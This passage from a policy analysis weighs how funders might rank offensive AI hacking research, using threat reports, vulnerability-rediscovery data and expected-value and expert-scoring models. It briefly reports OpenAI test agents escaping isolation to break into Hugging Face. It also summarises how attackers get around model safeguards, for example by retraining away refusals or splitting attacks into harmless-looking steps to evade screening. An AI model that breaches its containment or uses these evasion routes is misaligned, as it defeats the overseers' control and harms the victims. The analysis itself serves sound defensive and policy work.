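All these counts leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Google warned that its 2025 figures cover only detected and disclosed zero-days and may change as older incidents come to light. Its reports on attackers' use of AI draw on investigations by its subsidiary Mandiant, activity involving Gemini and its own research, according to the May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). An attacker who runs a private model and whose victims never call Mandiant is much less likely to appear in these reports. Current attack frameworks also leave obvious traces, so the record probably overrepresents clumsy attackers.

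Other biases exaggerate the threat. After two PHP flaws were patched in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most of them did not work, so counting AI-written exploits would overstate the danger. Many of the organisations reporting on AI attacks also sell protection against them. On the day Google published its November findings, its companion post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), promoted a defence product based on Gemini. XBOW, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which employs Dekel and Fakterman, have similar interests. But these companies also see more attacks than anyone else, so ignoring their reports would leave very little evidence.

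OpenAI has the opposite interest, since California has sued it over its agents' hacking that summer. But outside evidence supports its account of the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face detected and announced the attack before it knew who was responsible, and the two companies' separate investigations later found the same stolen credentials. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the models' behaviour and published their own report.

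Investigators can trace harm to a particular project when attackers copy recognisable software, as they did with ARTEX, but not when attackers learn a technique from a paper. The documented cases therefore give a rough minimum for the harm done through released tools, and almost no information about harm from published ideas.

That minimum includes stolen data about tens of thousands of people and access to a few thousand customer accounts. This harm is serious for the victims but far below the catastrophic events for which OpenAI designed its original framework. However, attackers had been using ARTEX for only about three months when the FBI issued its warning, and most of the record predates the strongest models of late 2026.

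### Where a ranking has influence

Ranking projects can reduce accidents more than other kinds of harm, because the people who choose a project also control how it runs. A laboratory could rank a hacking test low until it has a properly isolated network. It could also favor tests whose tasks all have known solutions. Neither change would give up much benefit, since a task nobody can solve measures very little.

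A ranking can affect the release of tools only when developers need funding or permission. A funder can favour a tool that goes to vetted defenders over one that goes on GitHub, and can treat public release as irreversible. But the ranking doesn't affect a developer who writes a framework alone and publishes it from a personal account, because that developer never submits a proposal. Refusing to fund a tool also achieves little if a similar one appears a month later.

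Ranking offensive research affects general AI products least, because their makers improve them for programmers and office workers. A company could still decide how much hacking practice to include in a model's training, and a ranking should cover that decision. The larger decisions, about who may use the finished model and what it refuses to do, come after the research.

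## Does declining to do the research keep the capability from attackers?

A funder who turns down a hacking project prevents misuse only if attackers would then lack the capability or get it later. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a position paper posted in February 2026, Terry Yue Zhuo and three other computer scientists argue that attackers will get hacking agents no matter what responsible researchers do, so refusing mainly leaves defenders unprepared.

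### The argument for building first

Zhuo and colleagues consider a criminal who wants money, has technical skill and can use the best available models, but is short of labour. They leave out state attackers. This criminal doesn't care which victim pays. An attack is worth trying when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost of the attempt. Suppose a small firm would pay $1,000 to get its files back, and one attempt in a hundred works. Each attempt is worth $10 on average. That wouldn't buy an hour of a skilled hacker's time, but an agent that costs $2 per attempt would make an average profit of $8, and it could try 10,000 firms.

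Agents can therefore be dangerous without being excellent hackers, as long as they are cheap to run. They could also help attackers earn more from each break-in. Ransomware gangs have mostly treated their victims alike because studying each one took too long, but an agent can read a company's documents and work out what the company would pay most to protect.

The paper concludes from this that attacks by AI agents are inevitable, and so far it has been right. In the same month, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI tools in their operations. The recorded attacks of the following summer went much further.

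The next premise is that safeguards on models won't stop these attackers. Zhuo and colleagues go through five kinds.

| Safeguard | What developers do | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Remove malware and exploits from the training data | A model that reasons well about code can devise attacks it has never seen |
| Refusal training | Teach the model to turn down harmful requests | People keep finding ways around refusals, and cheap retraining removes them |
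| Internal edits | Suppress activity inside the model that goes with harmful behaviour | Edits that work in one situation often fail in another, especially over long tasks |
| Screening | Block harmful-looking requests and answers | An attacker can split an attack into harmless-looking steps |
| Access control | Offer the model only through a service that the developer monitors | Restricted models can leak, and other people can build their own |

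These objections apply most strongly when attackers run a model on their own machines. A company that runs the model itself can look at a customer's whole session, which makes it harder to hide an attack by splitting it into small steps. The paper also judges safeguards by whether they stop a determined attacker in the end, but a safeguard that holds for a year is still worth having if the aim is to give defenders time.

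The conclusion is that defenders need attacking agents of their own. Ordinary security tools can point to a flaw, but they say little about which flaws attackers will choose or how they will combine them. An agent that attacks a copy of the defender's network shows both. Zhuo and colleagues make three proposals for building such agents responsibly:

1. **Better tests.** Researchers should build benchmarks for every stage of an attack. Existing ones left out some critical stages, such as chaining exploits together and controlling machines after a break-in.
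2. **Trained agents.** Most hacking agents in early 2026 were general models following a workflow that experts had designed. The paper wants agents that learn from practice on cyber ranges, where an exploit either works or doesn't and the agent gets a clear signal.
3. **Containment.** Each version of an agent would get a release tier according to its measured ability. The strongest would run only on isolated, audited ranges. Their owners would use the records of successful attacks to write patches and tests, and to train separate agents that can only defend. Those defensive agents could go to everyone.

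Zhuo and colleagues answer three alternative views, including that criminals may not adopt AI agents because the agents are unreliable, and that AI progress may stall. To the first, they reply that phishing kits were also unreliable at first, and criminals used them because they were cheap. To the second, they reply that assuming a stall is risky for security planning. Events since February have supported both replies.

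The paper concedes more to the remaining view, that teaching agents to hack is hard. Records of real attacks are scarce, agents use specialist security tools poorly, and new attacks differ from old ones. Even if researchers solved these problems, keeping the skill from criminals would be harder still. The paper proposes controlling who can use the system, but access control is one of the five safeguards it has just judged inadequate.

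### From "someone will build it" to "we should"

A cautious funder would first object that defenders' research could help attackers, which is not among the three views. Even if attackers will inevitably get a capability, a funder can influence when they get it.

Suppose that without a project, defenders would have an AI agent in 15 months and attackers would have it in 18. With the project, defenders have it in 6 months, but enough knowledge spreads that attackers have it in 12. The defenders' lead doubles from three months to six, but attackers also start six months sooner. The project is worthwhile only if defenders can repair enough in the extra three months to make up for the earlier attacks. Arguing that attackers would have succeeded eventually doesn't establish that defenders can do this.

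The prediction that rivals will build the agent anyway can also become partly self-fulfilling if several laboratories each build it for that reason. A single laboratory that holds back may change very little, and although a joint agreement could change more, Zhuo and colleagues don't discuss one.

The plan is also vulnerable to leaks, because the paper's warning that restricted models leak applies equally to the restricted agents it recommends. Isolation can fail too, as it did when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. Some of the plan's products would be useful to attackers even without a leak. The paper proposes turning cyber ranges into training environments, and attackers could do the same with any realistic range published as a benchmark.

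A leaked agent is most dangerous while it is better than anything attackers already have, and it gives them little once public models catch up. But the agent's special value to defenders lasts about as long, so a longer lead over public models increases both the project's benefit and the harm a leak would do.

In February, Zhuo and colleagues gave 55% as the best score on the CyBench hacking benchmark, described trained agents as "underexplored", and thought that AI agents might not routinely discover zero-days. By April, Claude Mythos Preview had completed all of CyBench and found thousands of serious flaws. Zhuo and colleagues were right that the capability was coming, but it came sooner than their paper suggested, and nobody had needed to carry out their research programme to get it. Refusing to fund the programme would not have kept the capability from anyone, and funding it would probably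 not have given defenders much of a head start.

### How long a lead lasts

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could use it first. Anthropic's Logan Graham expected other developers to match the model in 6 to 18 months (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) predicted that models at this level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. The two forecasts aren't independent, because Cheng, Lucas and colleagues also work with Anthropic's models.

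The first rival arrived much sooner. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, AISI published comparable scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The research organisation Epoch AI discusses critics' argument that the caution may have been excessive, since GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed. The absence of a catastrophe is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about slower harm, because criminals need time to build a new model into their operations.

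Open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can withdraw, matter more for this question than a rival company's service. In late 2026 the best of them were some months behind the leading closed models in general ability, though the gap in hacking could be wider or narrower. Still, a funder should assume a lead over attackers will last months, perhaps a year, unless there is a particular reason to expect longer.

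Mozilla could do enough in that time, but most open-source maintainers couldn't. By early November, the period in which Graham expected rivals to catch up had already begun, and most of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

Some of this slowness will persist however good the agents become. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. Attackers benefit, for example, because defenders have more bureaucracy and need their systems to work reliably. A hospital can't install a patch that might stop its equipment, while an attacker loses little when an exploit crashes. Defenders benefit because they decide how their networks are built and can watch what happens on them. Lohn concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attack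 or defence.

A head start over attackers helps organisations most when they can repair their own software quickly. To help others, a funder also has to pay for the repairs or start with programs that update automatically.

### When publication helps defenders more

Publishing research shortens defenders' lead over attackers, but it also helps defenders learn what to prepare for. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine which effect is larger.

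Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have had the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to apply it. The same two conditions limit what defenders gain. But defenders face further obstacles, because knowing about a threat doesn't remove it. An effective solution has to be possible, somebody has to work on it, and it has to reach the people at risk at a bearable cost.

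Applied to this subject, the factors give different answers for a single software flaw and for an agent that finds flaws.

| Factor | Publishing a flaw, with its patch | Publishing a hacking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Would they have had it anyway? | Some attackers might have found the flaw | Attackers would probably have had a similar agent within months |
| Can they use it? | Attackers need an exploit, which AI now writes quickly; defenders only need to install the patch | Attackers can use it at once; defenders need people to check and repair what it finds |
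| Does publication bring in people to work on a solution? | The software's makers know that the job is theirs | The work is spread over every program the agent can search |
| Does an effective solution exist? | Usually | Only flaw by flaw |
| What does it cost to spread the solution? | Little for a browser, a lot for hospital equipment | The same cost again for every flaw |

Computer security researchers have long told the makers of a program about a flaw and later published it. Shevlane and Dafoe found that people debating the publication of AI research had borrowed concepts and conclusions from this practice. They agreed that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but doubted that AI research in general would work the same way. Developers can usually patch a flaw in a program, but if a laboratory publishes a method for imitating anyone's voice from a few seconds of recording,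 no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe advised AI researchers to learn from other fields as well and to develop rules suited to their own problems.

The flaws a hacking agent finds are ordinary software flaws, and the old norms of responsible disclosure suit them well. The agent itself is more like the voice imitator, because fixing the flaws it has found leaves it just as able to find others. Responsible disclosure therefore doesn't justify a laboratory's decision to put an agent on GitHub.

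The framework doesn't weight its factors, so it can't settle cases where they conflict. It is useful mainly for showing which estimate a decision depends on. For hacking agents, much depends on the first factor, whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway. Researchers have tried to measure that for individual flaws.

### How often two people find the same flaw

A defender who finds and patches a flaw prevents no attacks if attackers would never have found it. Ozment (2005) attributes a strong version of this argument to Eric Rescorla, who held that hunting for flaws hardly reduces the number left in a product and that well-meaning finders are unlikely to come across the same flaws as attackers. Both claims depend on the *rediscovery rate*, the share of flaws that a second party finds independently.

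Two studies from 2017 gave quite different rates at which outsiders discover flaws that someone already holds privately. Ablon and Bogart, of the research organisation RAND, obtained a private collection of 207 zero-days and their exploits, built up over 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that they found a 5.7% chance of outsiders discovering a given flaw within a year, and a chance below 1% in the first 90 days. On average, a flaw remained unknown to the public for 6.9 years.

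Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used records of more than 2,600 flaws that people had reported to the makers of four pieces of software. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties reported it before the patch came out. For nearly all the data they used only flaws of high or critical severity. The overall rate was 12.7%, with large differences between products:

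- Android: 77 of 352 flaws, or 21.9%
- Firefox: 14%
- Chrome: 195 of 1,798 flaws, or 10.8%
- OpenSSL: 2 of 57 flaws, or about 3.5%

For both Android and Chrome, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

RAND studied how often the public discovers a flaw of the kind that a government might keep secret, while Herr and colleagues studied how often any two people report the same flaw, including fairly easy ones. Researchers from both teams pointed out in a joint talk, Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), that the length of time also matters.

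Both data sets have serious gaps. RAND's is small and came from a single source. The Harvard figures probably understate rediscovery, because people have little reason to report a flaw once there is a patch, and criminals don't report flaws at all. But some reporters inflate the figures by using several names to collect more than one reward, and two finders aren't fully independent if both read the same blog post about where to look. A leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency allowed a rare direct check. Other people had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak, but five are too few to estimate a rate.

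For ranking research, the Harvard figures are the better guide to the flaws a typical defensive project will report, and the RAND figures are better for more obscure flaws. These rates partly support Rescorla's argument, because other people would soon have found only 6 to 22 of every 100 flaws that a project finds, and many of those people would have been defenders.

### What AI does to the rediscovery rate

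These figures come from a time when people did most of the searching, and AI increases the number of searchers. Suppose that each team looking at a program has a 1% chance per year of finding a certain flaw. The chance that at least one team finds it is about 6% with six teams, which is close to RAND's figure, and 63% with 100 teams.

That calculation assumes the teams search independently. Teams that use the same model probably look in the same places, so once one finds a flaw, the others are more likely to find it too. Herr and colleagues made a similar point about *fuzzers*, programs that feed junk data to other software until it crashes. They wrote that when a tool is widely available, malicious groups are more likely to use it too.

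A large supply of flaws has the opposite effect. If a program contains 200 flaws that an agent could find and two agents each pick 100 at random, they will have about 50 in common. If it contains 10,000, they will have only about one in common. Software may have so many flaws within AI's reach that attackers and defenders rarely find the same ones.

The cases from 2026 suggest that the rate of discovery jumps when a new tool arrives. Five groups independently found the NGINX flaw that dated from 2015. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. According to Anthropic, it also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anyone estimating the risk from past rates would have thought these flaws very unlikely to be found, because those rates predated the better search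 tools.

Coincidences are more likely to make the news, so the NGINX case isn't enough to estimate a new rate, but it suggests that a project's benefit depends heavily on timing. Attackers may be about to find the same flaws that an agent finds in the first weeks after a strong new model comes out, so patching those flaws prevents the most harm. A year later, the easy flaws are gone or several other teams have reported them.

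*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Firefox and the software behind Chrome, found that some types of vulnerability are significantly more likely than others to be rediscovered. A defensive project could look for those types first. This would seem less impressive than finding obscure flaws, but each repair would be more likely to stop an attack.

### Hacking as a by-product

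Mythos Preview raises doubts about whether a funder can recognise offensive research when it arrives, which the argument so far has assumed. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train it on security tasks at all. Anthropic made the slightly narrower claim that it had not explicitly trained the model to have these capabilities. The model's ordinary programming exercises could therefore have included some security work, and outsiders can't inspect the training data.

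In OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss, too, o3's general ability mattered more than special training in hacking. This is because finding a flaw requires understanding what a program does and how that differs from what the programmer intended, and repairing software requires the same understanding.

The ability can also increase suddenly. Cheng and colleagues describe ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 old flaws in Chrome's V8 component. Mythos Preview wrote exploits that took full control of that component for 21 of them. No other model did this for any of the flaws with the same scaffold. On ExploitGym's 898 tasks, Mythos succeeded 157 times by the intended route, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI also considered Mythos a step up, though models were already improving fast. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks.

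If Anthropic's account is right, the company got this improvement without proposing any offensive project. It could discover the improvement only by testing the finished model. This is a good argument for the first of the three proposals by Zhuo and colleagues. A hacking benchmark has some misuse risk, but a developer without one may release a dangerous model by accident.

### What the scaffold adds

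A model's training is only one source of offensive capability. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tested how much the surrounding software contributes. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws, each of a different type, and some harmless code that looked suspicious. They searched it for flaws with several copies of a very small language model, which has 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and runs on an ordinary laptop.

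In the full scaffold, fixed rules picked out suspicious patterns in the code, and the copies of the model examined it in different roles. The system then ran the program on hand-made inputs and variations the model had written, while a standard tool watched for memory errors. This took about four minutes and found all nine flaws.

The researchers next removed the hand-made parts. Without them, the model found none of the nine planted flaws, if finding a flaw means producing an input that triggers it and crashes the program. It did point to two of the nine faulty lines, but named the right type of flaw for only one.

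| Set-up | Planted flaws found |
|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 9 of 9 |
| Without hand-made parts, judged by the lines the model cited | 2 of 9 |
| Without hand-made parts, judged by crashes | 0 of 9 |

The perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would perform on other software, because Riegler and colleagues had improved the scaffold over five versions using the same nine flaws. The difference between the set-ups is more informative. Conventional programming accounted for nearly all of the system's success, and another component had already made the one finding credited to the model.

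The experiment used only one tiny model, so it can't show whether a large model needs the same help. ExploitBench suggests that a large model needs less. Only Mythos and one other model on its public scoreboard reached full control. Mythos used the common scaffold. The other model had a private one but reached full control for only 2 of the 41 flaws, far fewer than Mythos. A good scaffold can make a weak model useful, but in ExploitBench it didn't make up for the difference between models.

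### A ranking that covers only labelled projects

A funder who ranks only proposals labelled "offensive" will miss much of the work that produces the capability. Some of the capability comes from training models in general programming skills, which companies do to sell coding assistants, and some comes from pattern-matching rules, test inputs and crash detectors, which security engineers have built for years without calling them AI or offensive.

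Declining a project labelled as offensive research keeps from attackers only what it would have added to the general models and free tools they can already use. The same limit applies to the project's benefits, because defenders can use those models and tools too. Supporters and critics of a hacking agent both tend to overstate its importance when they compare it with having no agent, rather than with what is already available.

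It is fairer to compare the proposed agent with the best general model that attackers can already use, running in a scaffold that anyone can download. Suppose the existing model solves 60 out of 100 realistic tasks in that scaffold and the proposed agent solves 63. Refusing the project would protect almost nobody, and funding it would help defenders just as little, so the money should probably go elsewhere. If the existing model solves 10 and the proposed agent solves 60, the project could greatly help both attackers and defenders, and the decision depends on who would receive the agent and how soon others would match it. The funder would have to repeat the comparison for each new generation of models, since a gap of 50 tasks could close within a year.

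Companies that train general models have no proposals for offensive research to rank, so they need a different procedure. They can test for hacking ability during training and decide in advance how they will respond to each level of ability.

Declining to do research has the most effect when general progress in AI would do little to give attackers the same capability. Zhuo and colleagues explain that hacking is hard to teach because records of real attacks are scarce, the tools are unfamiliar and the systems are unusual. A project that collected detailed attacks on one maker's infusion pumps and trained an agent on them would supply what a criminal with a general model lacks. Hospitals can't patch such devices quickly, so a leak would be unusually harmful. Declining that project, or keeping its data with the manufacturer, could delay attackers for much longer than declining to build another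 agent that searches web servers for flaws.

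## How can benefit and risk be combined in one ranking?

A funder who has estimated what each proposal would do for defenders and for attackers still needs a rule for ranking the proposals. The Sustainable Development Goals can't supply one because they have no weights. There are four main kinds of rule. The funder can add up each proposal's expected gains and losses, ask experts to score the proposals, put work that favours defence ahead of the rest, or forbid some work whatever its benefit.

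The choice of rule can decide whether a project is funded. For the proposal to train an agent on attacks against one maker's infusion pumps, a funder who adds up gains and losses would compare how many attacks the agent might prevent with how many it would make possible if it leaked. A panel of experts might give the proposal a high score because hospitals have few other ways to test the pumps. A funder with a defence-first rule would rank it below equipment that shields the pumps from the rest of the hospital's network. A funder who forbids some kinds of work might refuse it at once because a leak could kill patients.

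### Adding up gains and losses

This rule needs a common unit, such as money or lives, and a probability for each outcome. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla applied such reasoning to software flaws and doubted that looking for them improved software much. The data did not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years.

Rescorla explained the central step in a message to a cryptography mailing list that June. If a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and tells nobody, there is no reason to expect a break-in. The flaw becomes dangerous when attackers find it themselves or somebody discloses it.

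A simple model with illustrative numbers covers both possibilities. A project finds N flaws, and each causes a loss of L if attackers exploit it. Owners fix a share f of the flaws in time. Attackers would have found a share r without the project. The findings leak with probability q, and attackers then exploit every flaw that is still open.

Without the project, attackers exploit the share r, so the expected loss is N × L × r. With the project, only the unfixed share (1 − f) can cause a loss. Attackers exploit all of it if the findings leak and the share r of it if they don't, so the expected loss is N × L × (1 − f) × [q + (1 − q) × r]. Subtracting this from the loss without the project gives:

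Net benefit = N × L × [r × f − (1 − f) × q × (1 − r)]

The term r × f covers the attacks that the project prevents, on flaws that attackers would have found but owners fixed first. The other term covers the attacks that it causes, on unfixed flaws that attackers learn about only from the leak. The two are equal when the leak probability is:

q = r × f / ((1 − f) × (1 − r))

Above that value, the project does more harm than good. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 flaws, a loss of $1 million per flaw, r = 10% and a 5% chance of a leak.

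| | Owners fix 14% | Owners fix 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed in time | 140 | 800 |
| Of those, flaws attackers would have found | 14 | 80 |
| Unfixed flaws attackers would learn of only from a leak | 774 | 180 |
| Expected attacks caused by a leak | 38.7 | 9 |
| Net benefit | −$24.7 million | +$71 million |
| Break-even leak probability | About 2% | 44% |

The 14% matches Project Glasswing's early results for serious flaws, and the 80% matches the small German search. The 10% for r is within the range that researchers measured before people began using AI to search for flaws.

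If f and r add up to more than 100%, the project is worthwhile even when a leak is certain, because owners will have fixed more flaws than attackers would have missed.

### When repairs run short

In this example, the share of flaws that get fixed matters more than the number found. Suppose the project whose owners fix 14% of the flaws it finds competes with a smaller one that finds 200 flaws and gets 80% of them fixed. With no risk of a leak, the large project prevents 14 attacks and the small one prevents 16. With a 5% risk of a leak, the large project loses $24.7 million and the small one gains $14.2 million. A ranking by flaws found would put the large project first.

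The difference grows if maintainers can fix only a limited number of flaws in time, say 140, however many are reported. Each further finding then brings no benefit and adds an expected loss of $45,000 because it might leak. The project does net harm once it has found more than about 450 flaws. Each additional repair is worth $145,000, because it removes both the risk of a leak and the risk that attackers find the flaw themselves.

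A funder who can pay for either a better search agent or more maintainers should therefore choose maintainers until they have caught up. A laboratory can also slow its search or report only the most serious findings. One reason to treat search and repair as a single proposal is that an agent can rank first or last depending on whether it comes with a repair team.

More findings let maintainers choose the most dangerous flaws to fix first. The model leaves out this benefit of searching because, in the model, every flaw causes the same loss. If a few flaws account for most of the danger, a long list could be worth having even when maintainers can deal with only a small part of it.

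### What the sum leaves out

Readers of the mailing list soon found weaknesses in Rescorla's reasoning, some of which also apply to this model. Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that, in his experience, people tend to find the same flaws. Rescorla replied that this was an open question and needed more study. In this model, if attackers would have found half the flaws anyway, the break-even leak probability for the project with few repairs rises from 2% to 16%.

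In an exchange with Rescorla, Birger Toedtmann objected that the economic reasoning left out the damage from large-scale automated attacks. Such attacks mean that the loss per flaw isn't constant. A worm could reach thousands of companies through the same flaw that a criminal working by hand may use to rob a few. A leak of several hundred working exploits at once might also do more damage than if attackers found the same flaws one at a time over several years.

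The assumption that attackers exploit every flaw they know about is inaccurate, since they use only about one disclosed flaw in a hundred. But this error doesn't change the break-even probability if attackers use the same fraction of the flaws they discover and the flaws that leak, because the gains and the losses then shrink in proportion.

Ariel Waissbein of Core Security thought the real benefit came later, when the security community learned from its mistakes and found lasting solutions. A project that shows programmers how to avoid a whole type of flaw may be worth far more than its list of findings, but the model doesn't count that extra value.

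The model also omits the harm to owners who patch late, outages from hurried repairs, new flaws that attackers find with a leaked agent, and accidents during tests.

Finally, the sum counts a dollar lost by a bank the same as a dollar lost by a village clinic. A funder can give the clinic's losses more weight, but how much more is a moral judgement that can't be derived from the calculation.

These gaps make the dollar totals unreliable. The model is more useful for finding which estimate could change the decision. A rough guess about the laboratory's security is good enough if a project breaks even at a leak probability of 44%, but a project that breaks even at 2% requires a much better estimate than anyone can currently make.

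### Scoring by experts

A panel of experts can consider factors that a formula leaves out, and it can produce a ranking when nobody has measured the probabilities. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (July 2026) used a panel to rank 68 projects for making AI and the systems around it more secure. Most of these projects are defensive, but a funder could use the same method to rank offensive research.

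The researchers worked in four stages:

1. They interviewed five senior experts and drew up a list of 60 possible projects.
2. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added ideas, and the researchers merged duplicates. Each expert then rated the projects' importance from 1 to 5, and could leave some unrated.
3. Seven other experts scored the effort that each project would take.
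4. Two researchers counted the existing efforts on each project, leaving out those too small to make substantial progress.

Before averaging the importance ratings, Gekker and colleagues converted the five scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. They chose these numbers to match the wording of the guide that the experts had used. A single 5 therefore counts as much as ten 4s or a hundred 3s, and a 1 counts against the project. They then calculated:

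Cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" is a simple way to account for the counterfactual effect. If four groups already work on a problem, a fifth gets one-fifth of the credit. This avoids the multiple counting that the SDGs allow. But it assumes that every group contributes equally, which is rarely true, and the count can't include secret work in companies and governments.

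Dividing importance by effort and existing work can reverse the ranking. A national strategy for deterring other countries from stealing or sabotaging American AI had the highest importance score, 46.89. A public collection of security guides and tools, which the agenda calls a resource hub, scored only 8.75. On cost-effectiveness, the hub came first with 2.29, while the strategy scored 0.18. The strategy's importance score was more than five times the hub's, but its combined figure for effort and existing work was about 68 times the hub's (roughly 260 against 3.8).

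Such a result makes sense for a small charity that could build the hub but could never write a national strategy. It is less helpful to a government with the resources for both. A government can't get the benefit of the strategy by building five or six hubs, because a second hub would mostly repeat the first. A funder can use cost-effectiveness to decide where the next small amount of effort would achieve the most, but importance is a better guide to what the whole programme must eventually include.

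### How few votes decide the order

The conversion to a scale ending at 100 makes the ranking very sensitive to individual votes. With 14 experts, changing one vote from 5 to 4 lowers a project's average by 6.4 points. The ten most important projects span only 11.7 points, so one changed vote can move a project past several others.

The real sensitivity was often greater, because not everyone rated every project. The deterrence strategy's average of 46.89 is possible on this scale only if nine experts rated it. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its average would have fallen by 10 points, moving it from first place to seventh.

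The nine votes can also be worked out from the published averages and standard deviations. Four people gave the strategy a 5, two a 4, two a 3 and one a 2, for an average of 4.0 on the original scale. The three projects ranked just below it averaged between 4.25 and 4.36. The deterrence strategy came first because the conversion favors projects with some enthusiastic supporters, even when others think them unimportant.

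The hub's first place was even less secure. The figures imply that 12 experts rated it and only one gave it a 5. If that expert had given it a 4, its importance would have fallen from 8.75 to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness to about 0.33, putting it well outside the top ten.

Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that small panels are sensitive to individual judgements and that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings. They publish the figures that make these checks possible. The steep scale can also be defended, since the best projects may be ten times as valuable as good ones, and an ordinary average would hide that. But it needs far more than nine votes. With so few, a funder should treat the top ten as a group and give little weight to the order within it.

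The single rating for importance causes another problem for offensive research. One expert might give a 3 to a harmless project that is slightly useful, while another gives a 3 to a project that is very useful and very dangerous. The funder might want to drop the harmless project and restrict access to the dangerous one. Separate ratings for benefit and misuse risk would show the difference, but the funder would then need another rule for combining them.

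### Who designed the survey

Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which tests the security of AI systems for laboratories and governments. Two of them co-founded it and own part of it. According to the disclosure statement, several of the agenda's recommendations match services that Irregular sells, including the proposals to audit AI companies and to specify top-level *red-teaming* (simulated attacks by testers). These two projects had the second- and third-highest cost-effectiveness scores, 1.74 and 1.27. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop.

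Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for overseeing AI agents. According to the statement, the recommendations on controlling agents could expand the market for the company's products.

To offset these interests, RAND, the research organisation that co-produced the agenda, sent it to independent reviewers with no financial stake in the outcome. The reviewers received the full disclosure before they started. RAND asked them whether the design of the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour the authors' companies, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

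That is a stronger safeguard than a disclosure alone. The votes also came from outside experts, which limited the authors' control over the result. But reviewers of the finished paper can't tell how the ranking would have looked if other people had written the first list of projects. The disclosure isn't evidence that anyone rigged the scores, either. Auditing and red-teaming may score well because they are good ideas, and people who believe in them are likely to found companies that offer them.

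The same problem would arise in a ranking of offensive research, because the people who know most about hacking agents tend to build or sell them. A funder could ask people without a commercial interest to draw up the list, and could announce the scoring scale before anyone votes.

### Putting defence first

*Differential technology development* means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It appeals particularly to people who accept Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability technology can provide. If so, refusing to develop something only delays it, but the order of arrival can still make an enormous difference. Sandberg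 suggests that vaccines could have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas if they had existed before long sea voyages began.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into advice for funders and regulators in *Differential technology development*. They suggest delaying or stopping some technologies that increase risk and favoring three kinds that reduce it. Co-author Sandberg gives examples of each kind in his chapter. The last column below adds possible equivalents for hacking agents.

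| Kind | How it reduces risk | Sandberg's example | For hacking agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the dangerous technology itself | Locks against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons | Controls that keep an agent on its assigned target |
| Defensive technology | Protects people without changing the dangerous technology | Seat belts and airbags | A tool that tests patches on hospital equipment |
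| Substitute technology | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Clean energy in place of fossil fuels | A tool that rewrites old programs in a safer language |

The defensive and substitute tools also rank high when a funder adds up gains and losses. Testing patches on hospital equipment increases the share of flaws that owners fix in time, and it produces no list of exploits that could leak. The two rules are therefore likely to give similar rankings to the most clearly defensive projects.

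Sandberg thinks the approach works best when a technology acts directly on the problem, people can agree on whether it has worked, and it improves on something that already exists. A neglected field is also promising, because a little money can speed it up a great deal. Patch testing fits this description well, because it is dull work and anyone can see whether the equipment still runs afterwards.

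Defensive projects have a further advantage when many organisations act independently. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous tool is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes it is about 65%, and a single release is enough to make misuse possible. A good protective tool likewise needs only one funder to recognise its value. A funder can therefore speed up defence on its own, but usually needs others to cooperate in delaying offence.

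The weak point is predicting which technologies will turn out to be protective. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces could avoid reflecting radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers used it to build a stealth bomber. Sandberg considers prediction especially unreliable for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects, and most hacking agents run on general-purpose models.

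Sandbrink and colleagues call the approach a lens for generating options, which people should then assess more broadly, and say it can't replace wider governance. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the idea but still requires people to foresee a technology's effects and be able to change its timing, both of which are possible only some of the time.

### Telling defence from offence

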